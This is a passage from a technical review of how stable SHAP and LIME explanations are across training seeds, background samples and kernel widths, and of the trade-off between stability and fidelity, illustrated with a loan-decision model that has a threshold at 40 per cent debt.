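Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the input fixed and varied the random seeds for model training and background sampling separately. In one experiment they trained each model with different seeds and kept the explainer's settings. In the other they kept the trained model and drew five different backgrounds of 100 rows. They used two small datasets, German Credit (988 people) and Diabetes (392), and two large ones, ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit (about 45,000 people each). They tested five types of model, ranging from a decision tree to the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data.

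Each pair of runs was scored by the straight-line distance between the two lists of attributions, the Jaccard distance between their top three features, and rank-biased overlap, which compares the two rankings from the top down and gives the highest ranks the most weight. The amount each feature's attribution changed was also recorded, to find the features responsible.

Retraining generally caused more disagreement than redrawing the background on the small datasets, with exceptions for some models, but less on the large ones. Hwang and colleagues consider the small-dataset result consistent with models varying more when trained on little data.

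Disagreements between runs were compared with random reference models to judge whether they were large. For distances, the reference divides a total attribution of 0.4 among the features at random, and for rankings it shuffles a common order. Almost no pair of runs exceeded the reference for distance, but many more did for rankings. With the FT-Transformer and random backgrounds, 28 per cent of pairs exceeded the reference for the top three features on German Credit, 30 per cent on Diabetes, 24 per cent on ACS Income and 49 per cent on Give Me Some Credit. On German Credit the threshold was 0.298, and replacing one of three features gives a Jaccard distance of 0.5, so any change in the set exceeded the threshold.

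This seems to contradict the experiment with binned ages, where the sizes of the attributions changed but their rankings did not, because the two experiments judge change by different standards. With ten features, the paper's reference formula gives a distance threshold of about 0.125, nearly a third of the total attribution. The experiment with binned ages compared changes with each explainer's own noise, and KernelSHAP's noise floor was 0.0003 for a single feature. A shift of 0.02 in one attribution is therefore far above that noise floor but well below the distance threshold. The ranking results also depend on how close the features are in importance. On Give Me Some Credit, two runs with different random backgrounds disagreed about the most important feature 43 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent on German Credit and 6 per cent on Diabetes.

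Hwang and colleagues don't attribute all of the explainer's variation to the background, because the seed did not control the draws when KernelSHAP sampled coalitions. This problem should mainly affect German Credit, whose 16 features form 65,536 coalitions, far more than the budget of 1,024. The other datasets have at most ten features, so the budget covered all their coalitions. A run with the full training data as background supports this. Disagreement on Diabetes fell to zero, but on German Credit between 9 and 13 per cent of pairs still had different top-three sets with the two types of neural network. Since the background no longer changed, the sampled coalitions are the obvious source of the remaining disagreement.

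They also changed the neighbourhood while keeping the model fixed. Replacing the random rows with 100 cluster centres made repeated runs agree much better, but moved the explanations away from those computed with the full training data. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89 per cent of the explanations with cluster centres exceeded the top-three threshold when compared with the full-data explanation, against 6 per cent with random rows. A user who looked only at run-to-run agreement would therefore have chosen the cluster centres, even though they changed the target more.

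The arm with different training seeds measures how far an explanation would change if the lender trained the model again. Testing how rough one model is requires comparing its explanations of two neighbouring inputs. Two networks trained with different seeds can both be smooth and still rely on different features, so their explanations of the same applicant differ although each is stable for neighbouring applicants. Conversely, the lending model is a fixed rule, so retraining would add no variation, but its explanations jump when debt crosses 40 per cent.

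### Splitting the variance between models and random draws

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, put the two-stage idea into a formula. Let $\Theta$ be a randomly trained model, $\Xi$ the explainer's random draws, $R$ the resulting attribution of one feature, and $m(\Theta)$ its average over the draws for that model. Then

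$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = \operatorname{Var}_\Theta\big(m(\Theta)\big) + \mathbb{E}_\Theta\big[\operatorname{Var}_\Xi(R \mid \Theta)\big]$$

The first term is the variation between models and the second is the average noise within a model. The formula is the law of total variance and holds whenever the draws are independent of the model.

Estimating the two terms takes at least two runs per model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a user trains 20 networks and runs LIME five times on each. The variance within a network averages 0.0004, and the variance of the 20 averages is 0.0010. That second figure still includes a fifth of the variance within a network, 0.00008, so the variance between models is 0.00092. This is 70 per cent of the total variance, 0.00132. With one run per network, the user could estimate only the total. Chen and colleagues ran LIME once per network and acknowledge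 that their experiment does not separate the two terms.

Their test of changed inputs is closer to the subject, though it uses occlusion instead of LIME or SHAP. They trained five networks to recognise faults in electrical voltage signals and compared the average explanation of a signal with that of a distorted copy. When they made the signal 5 per cent stronger or weaker, the correlation between the two explanations was about 0.7. It was 0.40 when they added random noise with a thousandth of the signal's power, and 0.14 with ten times as much noise. Occlusion makes no random draws, so these are changes in the target explanation. They kept the size of the occluded window fixed, so the test cannot separate its effect from that of the networks.

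*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) applies the law of total variance to SHAP values over training seeds and data points. It shows that, across retrained models, the variance of a feature's average importance is at most the average variance of its importance for single inputs. It infers that rankings for single inputs flip between models at least as often as the overall ranking does. This inference can fail because averaging over inputs can change the gap between two features. For example, if one feature dominates for half the applicants and another for the rest, their overall importance is nearly equal, so the overall ranking may flip with every retraining even though each applicant's own ranking never changes. The formula also omits sampling noise, and it compares different models at one input rather than neighbouring inputs under one model.

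The formula is unnecessary if the explainer makes no random draws. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) retrains logistic regressions on gene data and explains them with a deterministic version of SHAP, so any difference between two SHAP explanations of a patient comes from the models. The paper also uses LIME, which adds sampling variance, so differences between LIME explanations reflect both the models and the sampling.

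### What a complete experiment would need

No published study appears to have measured all three causes on the same pairs of neighbouring inputs. The work with binned ages includes a noise floor and keeps the model fixed, but does not vary the neighbourhood or smooth the forest. Hwang and colleagues vary the background and the training seed at a fixed input. The variance formulas omit the neighbourhood.

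Computing time doesn't explain the gap, at least for small tabular datasets. An experiment with 100 pairs of applicants, two neighbourhoods, and one model in its original and smoothed forms would need 800 explanations if KernelSHAP evaluates every coalition. The experiment on the Adult data took about 2.5 seconds per explanation with 1,500 coalitions, so evaluating all 4,096 would take about seven seconds, and the whole set about an hour and a half. Sampling coalitions instead, with 20 runs per explanation, would need 16,000 runs, or about eleven hours at 2.5 seconds each. Smoothing would add to both totals because it multiplies the time for half of the explanations by the number of noisy copies.

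## Whether an explanation should be more stable than the model

Suppose two nearly identical loan applicants get different explanations, and the lender traces the difference to a jump in the model's prediction. People can still disagree about whether the explainer should reflect that jump or describe only what holds for both applicants.

### Debugging a model and understanding the world

At the end of their 2018 paper, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether an explanation should be robust when the model is not. They imagine an image classifier that relies partly on the object and partly on background noise. The object matters in every image, but which noisy pixels matter varies from image to image. They ask whether the explanation should include those pixels.

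They doubt there is an absolute answer and think it depends on the purpose. Someone debugging the model needs an exact trace from the output back to the inputs, so the explanation should include the noisy pixels. Someone who wants to understand both the model and the phenomenon it describes needs the aspects of the input that the model uses consistently for nearby inputs. For this purpose, they write, the explanation may need to be even more robust than the model.

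The paper's introduction gives two general reasons for wanting stability. The first is that an explanation can be valid around a point only if it stays roughly constant there. The second is that a robust explanation can stand in for the complex model near the input. The second reason confuses stability with fidelity, because an explainer that returns the same list for every input is perfectly stable, but its list can't stand in for the model anywhere. The first reason is stronger, since an explanation that applies at a debt of 40.1 per cent and not at 39.9 is a poor guide to credit risk in general.

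The argument from purpose also assumes that unstable influences are artefacts and stable ones are real, and either assumption can be false. A classifier may consistently recognise boats by the water around them, and a stable explanation would then give the water a high score. Real phenomena also have thresholds. If a state benefit stops at a fixed income and the output of a household finance model jumps at that income, the jump is correct, and an explanation that leaves it out is worse for both readers.

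### What a steadier explanation gets wrong

The opposing argument is that an explanation smoother than the model is wrong about the model. The size of the error has a lower limit. Let $\psi$ be the steadier explanation and $\phi$ the exact one. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|\psi(x)-\phi(x)\| + \|\psi(x')-\phi(x')\| \;\ge\; \|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\| - \|\psi(x)-\psi(x')\|$$

The left side is the total error at the two inputs. The right side is the amount by which $\psi$ reduces the distance between the two explanations, so $\psi$ can be more stable than $\phi$ only by introducing error.

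For the applicant who earns 30,000, the exact Shapley values for income and debt are (−0.30, −0.30) at a debt of 40.1 per cent and (−0.10, 0.30) at 39.9 per cent. These are 0.63 apart, so an explainer that gives the same values at both debt levels must have an average error of at least 0.32. The midpoint, (−0.20, 0), achieves this minimum. Adding its values to the average prediction of 0.70 gives 0.50 at both debt levels, but the model predicts 0.10 at 40.1 per cent and 0.90 at 39.9 per cent.

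A defender of stability can reply that the inequality measures error against $\phi$, and that someone studying credit risk does not need to know the exact behaviour of one model at 40 per cent. This is fair, but the explanation then no longer describes the model that made the decision, and its reader should know this.

Khan and colleagues, who want explainers to be robust, warn that robustness "can sometimes be at odds with correctness" and that its usefulness depends on the application. In five of their eight OpenXAI comparisons of LIME and SHAP, the method with higher astuteness, their measure of robustness, had lower faithfulness, meaning that altering the features it ranked as important changed the prediction less. One method scored higher on both measures in two comparisons, and faithfulness was tied in the last. Eight comparisons are too few to establish a general conflict, but they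 show that the more stable explainer isn't always the more faithful one.

### The price of more samples

Nobody in this dispute defends sampling noise, which doesn't help the engineer understand the model or the analyst understand the world. Both should want more samples, which reduce the noise without changing $\phi$. The only drawback is the extra computing time. For a lender that explains 100,000 decisions a year with LIME's default settings, cutting the typical error to a quarter of its size would raise the number of predictions from 500 million to 8 billion a year.

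### The price of a wider kernel

Widening LIME's kernel requires no extra predictions, but the explanation then approximates the model over a larger region around the input. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) studied the trade-off between fidelity and stability in *OptiLIME*. They measure fidelity, which they call adherence, with the $R^2$ of LIME's linear fit. For stability, they run LIME repeatedly on one input and compute two indices. The Variables Stability Index measures how consistently the runs select the same features, and the Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures how similar each feature's coefficient is across runs. All three measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

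Their demonstration uses a single feature. They generated points from the curve $y = x\sin x + 10$, kept 20 of them, and fitted a degree-five polynomial as the model. As the kernel widened, $R^2$ fell and the CSI rose at every point they tested. Both effects follow from textbook statistics, since a straight line fits a curve less well over a longer stretch, and a slope estimated from widely spread points varies less from sample to sample.

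OptiLIME turns this into a rule: choose the lowest acceptable $R^2$, then use the widest kernel that reaches it. Since each run of LIME gives a slightly different $R^2$, the program searches for the width with Bayesian optimisation, which needs a function with a peak at the right place. For a requested level $\tilde R^2$, that function is

$$l(w) = \begin{cases} R^2(w) & \text{if } R^2(w) \le \tilde R^2 \\ 2\tilde R^2 - R^2(w) & \text{if } R^2(w) > \tilde R^2 \end{cases}$$

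If the requested $R^2$ is 0.9, a kernel width that gives an $R^2$ of 0.95 scores only 0.85, so the search tries wider kernels until $R^2$ is about 0.9.

Visani and colleagues applied the rule, again with an $R^2$ of 0.9, to a gradient boosting model of the risk of death, trained on a medical survey of 14,407 people with 79 features. In the explanations they show for two people, one more year of age added 3.56 points to the predicted risk of a 65-year-old and 0.79 to that of a 49-year-old. The younger person's explanation needed a narrower kernel to reach the same $R^2$, probably because the model is more curved near that person, and this lowered the stability indices. The two searches took 123 and 147 seconds on a laptop. Users can get steadier results by choosing a lower $R^2$, but Visani and colleagues warn that the explanation then becomes more global, averaging over many local bends in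 the model.

These indices measure run-to-run variation, which the user could also reduce with more rows and no loss of fidelity. Whether a wider kernel brings the explanations of two neighbours closer together depends on the shape of the model. Take $f(x) = x^2$ and C-LIME, the version without bins, with a sampling width of $\sigma$. The fitted slope is $2x$ at every width, so widening the kernel does nothing for two neighbours. It does damage the fit:

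$$R^2 = \frac{2x^2}{2x^2 + \sigma^2}$$

At $x = 1$ this is 0.995 for a width of 0.1 and 0.67 for a width of 1. With $f(x) = \sin(10x)$, a wider kernel does help. C-LIME's slope varies between −6.1 and 6.1 at a width of 0.1, but only between −0.11 and 0.11 at a width of 0.3. A wide neighbourhood makes the explanation more stable by averaging out bumps narrower than itself, and the dispute is over whether an explanation should include those bumps.

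OptiLIME could even make the explanations of neighbouring inputs less alike. It chooses a separate width for each input by a noisy search, so two nearly identical applicants may get different widths, and that difference is sometimes enough to flip a coefficient's sign. Visani and colleagues did not compare neighbouring inputs. No later work seems to have settled how to choose the width. *Green LIME* (2025) describes the choice as still under discussion and recommends a small width for highly non-linear models.

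### The price of a smoother model

The remaining remedy is to smooth the model. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) proves stability guarantees for one way of doing this. In the paper, an explanation is a selection of features, such as the quarter of an image's patches that SHAP scores highest. It is stable if adding more features to the selection doesn't change the model's predicted class. This is a different property from giving similar inputs similar explanations. In the paper's opening example, an image classifier gives a photograph a 98.72 per cent probability of being a goldfish, and 95.86 per cent when it sees only the selected patches. With one more patch, the top class becomes "axolotl" at 55.14 per cent.

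Multiplicative Smoothing replaces the classifier $h$ by an average over random masks. Each mask keeps each feature with probability $\lambda$ and sets the others to zero, and the smoothed model $f$ returns the average of $h$ over the masks. Adding one patch to the selection can change what $h$ sees only in the masks that keep that patch, which are a share $\lambda$ of the total. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the average moves by at most $\lambda$. Adding $r$ patches can therefore lower the top class by at most $\lambda r$ and raise the runner-up by at most $\lambda r$, so the predicted class is safe up to a radius of

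$$r = \frac{g_A - g_B}{2\lambda}$$

where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the smoothed probabilities of the two leading classes. If they are 0.8 apart, $\lambda = 1/4$ gives a radius of 1.6, which guarantees one extra patch, and $\lambda = 1/8$ guarantees three. The gap can't exceed 1, so a $\lambda$ above 1/2 guarantees nothing and a $\lambda$ of 1/8 covers at most four of the 64 patches in their images. The guarantee is cautious, because their attempts to break the explanations by direct search often failed until they had changed up to half of the image.

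Smoothing lowers accuracy. At $\lambda = 1/8$, the classifier receives on average only two of every 16 selected patches. Xue and colleagues (2023) retrained their models on masked inputs for each value of $\lambda$, but accuracy still fell as $\lambda$ fell, most for ResNet50, a convolutional network, and less for the two transformer models. They call the loss small. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a sequel that shares two of the first paper's three authors, describes the trade-off as severe and notes that the guarantee covers the smoothed model, not the original. Each prediction also takes 64 runs of the classifier.

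Jin and colleagues therefore certify the original model. They run many trials, each adding up to $r$ random features to the selection, and measure the survival rate, the fraction of trials in which the predicted class stays the same. By a standard inequality, about 150 trials are enough to estimate this rate to within 0.1 with 90 per cent confidence. The method does not reduce accuracy, but it gives no worst-case guarantee, because a single harmful patch hardly affects an average over random additions. They also found that mild smoothing, with $\lambda$ of at least 0.5, often raised the survival rate while preserving most of the accuracy.

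Masking can also create jumps. In the two-feature lending model with $\lambda = 1/2$ and hidden features set to zero, an applicant who earns 42,000 has an original prediction of 0.90 whether the debt is 40.1 or 39.9 per cent of income. A quarter of the masks hide the income but keep the debt. The model then receives an income of zero and returns 0.10 if the debt is 40.1 per cent. The smoothed prediction is therefore 0.70 at 40.1 per cent and 0.90 at 39.9 per cent, a jump that the original model did not have. Xue and colleagues designed the method for images and text, where hiding a piece is less drastic than setting an income to zero, but the example shows that smoothing changes the model itself.

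### Scoring stability and fidelity together

A few studies from 2025 and 2026 measure both stability and fidelity. In *ProfileXAI* (2025), LIME scored better on stability without an obvious loss of fidelity. On heart disease data, its local Lipschitz estimate was below 0.7, against roughly 1.7 to 2.0 for SHAP. Its infidelity, the gap between the change in output that an explanation implies and the change that occurs, was at most 0.30. But the gap between the Lipschitz estimates is hard to interpret, because LIME coefficients and Shapley values measure different things and can differ in size for that reason alone.

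*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* found that fidelity and stability can be almost unrelated. LIME's median $R^2$ stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 for every binning of age, even with three equal-width bins, where the attribution of age moved well beyond its noise floor. KernelSHAP's attributions added up to the prediction almost perfectly in all 3,240 explanations, whether or not they had moved, because the method forces them to. When several explanations fit equally well, a user can therefore choose the most stable one without losing fidelity.

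The fidelity score can mislead because LIME can reduce its error around an input by matching the model's prediction at that input less closely. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) finds that LIME often has a smaller fitting error than an alternative method. This advantage was largest where LIME's linear formula, evaluated at the input, missed the model's prediction by about 1.0 or more, and it vanished as that gap closed.

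Combining robustness and fidelity in one number is even riskier. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Trust Score, a weighted average of the two, and tries it on 253 records about malnutrition in Madagascar. TreeSHAP on a gradient boosting model had the highest robustness, 0.978, but for some inputs it had returned a list of zeros. The program added a tiny constant to each zero and rescaled the list, which gave every feature an equal share. Two such lists are identical, so explanations with no content are scored as perfectly robust. The fidelity formula is also flawed. According to the paper, a score near 1 means that masking the top features shifts the prediction noticeably, but the printed formula gives 1 when the prediction doesn't change at all.

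### The refused applicant and the engineer

Ralinirina and colleagues suggest giving stability more weight when the audience is non-technical staff and fidelity more weight when it is a regulator. A refused loan applicant is usually non-technical too, and has good reasons to want a stable explanation. Two neighbours may compare their letters. An applicant who tries again in six months will have slightly different figures and will want the old reasons still to apply. Both are good reasons to remove sampling noise and the bin edges that made age count against an applicant aged 39.9 and in favour of one aged 40.1.

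They don't justify smoothing over a jump in the model. For the applicant who earns 30,000 and has debt of 40.1 per cent, explaining the smoothed lending model, which averages predictions over nearby debts, gives Shapley values of −0.201 for income and −0.003 for debt. The applicant would conclude that the debt hardly mattered, even though cutting it by 0.2 percentage points would have raised the prediction to 0.90. The exact values, −0.30 for each feature, at least attribute half of the problem to debt.

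The smoothed explanation would be correct if the lender also used the smoothed model to decide. The prediction would then be about 0.50, and a debt 0.2 points lower would raise it by only 0.008. So a lender who wants smooth explanations should accept smooth decisions and any loss of accuracy. A lender who keeps the original model can give the exact attributions and explain their limits by adding that the refusal depends on debt above 40 per cent combined with income of 40,000 or less. The explanation cards that Günther and colleagues propose could include such a statement.

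An applicant who has been refused a loan has a purpose closer to debugging the model than to understanding the phenomenon. The applicant wants to know what decided this case and what would change the decision, and both answers depend on the model as it is, including its quirks. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had the more stable explanation in mind for a reader more like an analyst at the lender who studies why borrowers default. Repayment is unlikely to collapse at exactly 40 per cent, so an average over nearby debts is a sensible summary for the analyst, provided that the data show the same gradual trend.

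An engineer looking for a fault needs to see the jump. Debt's attribution goes from −0.30 to 0.30 when the debt falls by 0.2 points, which leads the engineer to the threshold. The engineer can then check whether the 40 per cent limit is a credit policy or an artefact of a few training rows. Noise sends the engineer after jumps that don't exist, so this reader has the most to gain from computing $\phi$ exactly. The engineer may also want the settings that make explanations least stable. Comparing the two applicants who earn 42,000 doesn't reveal the fault if the background is high earners, but it does if the background is a low earner with high debt.
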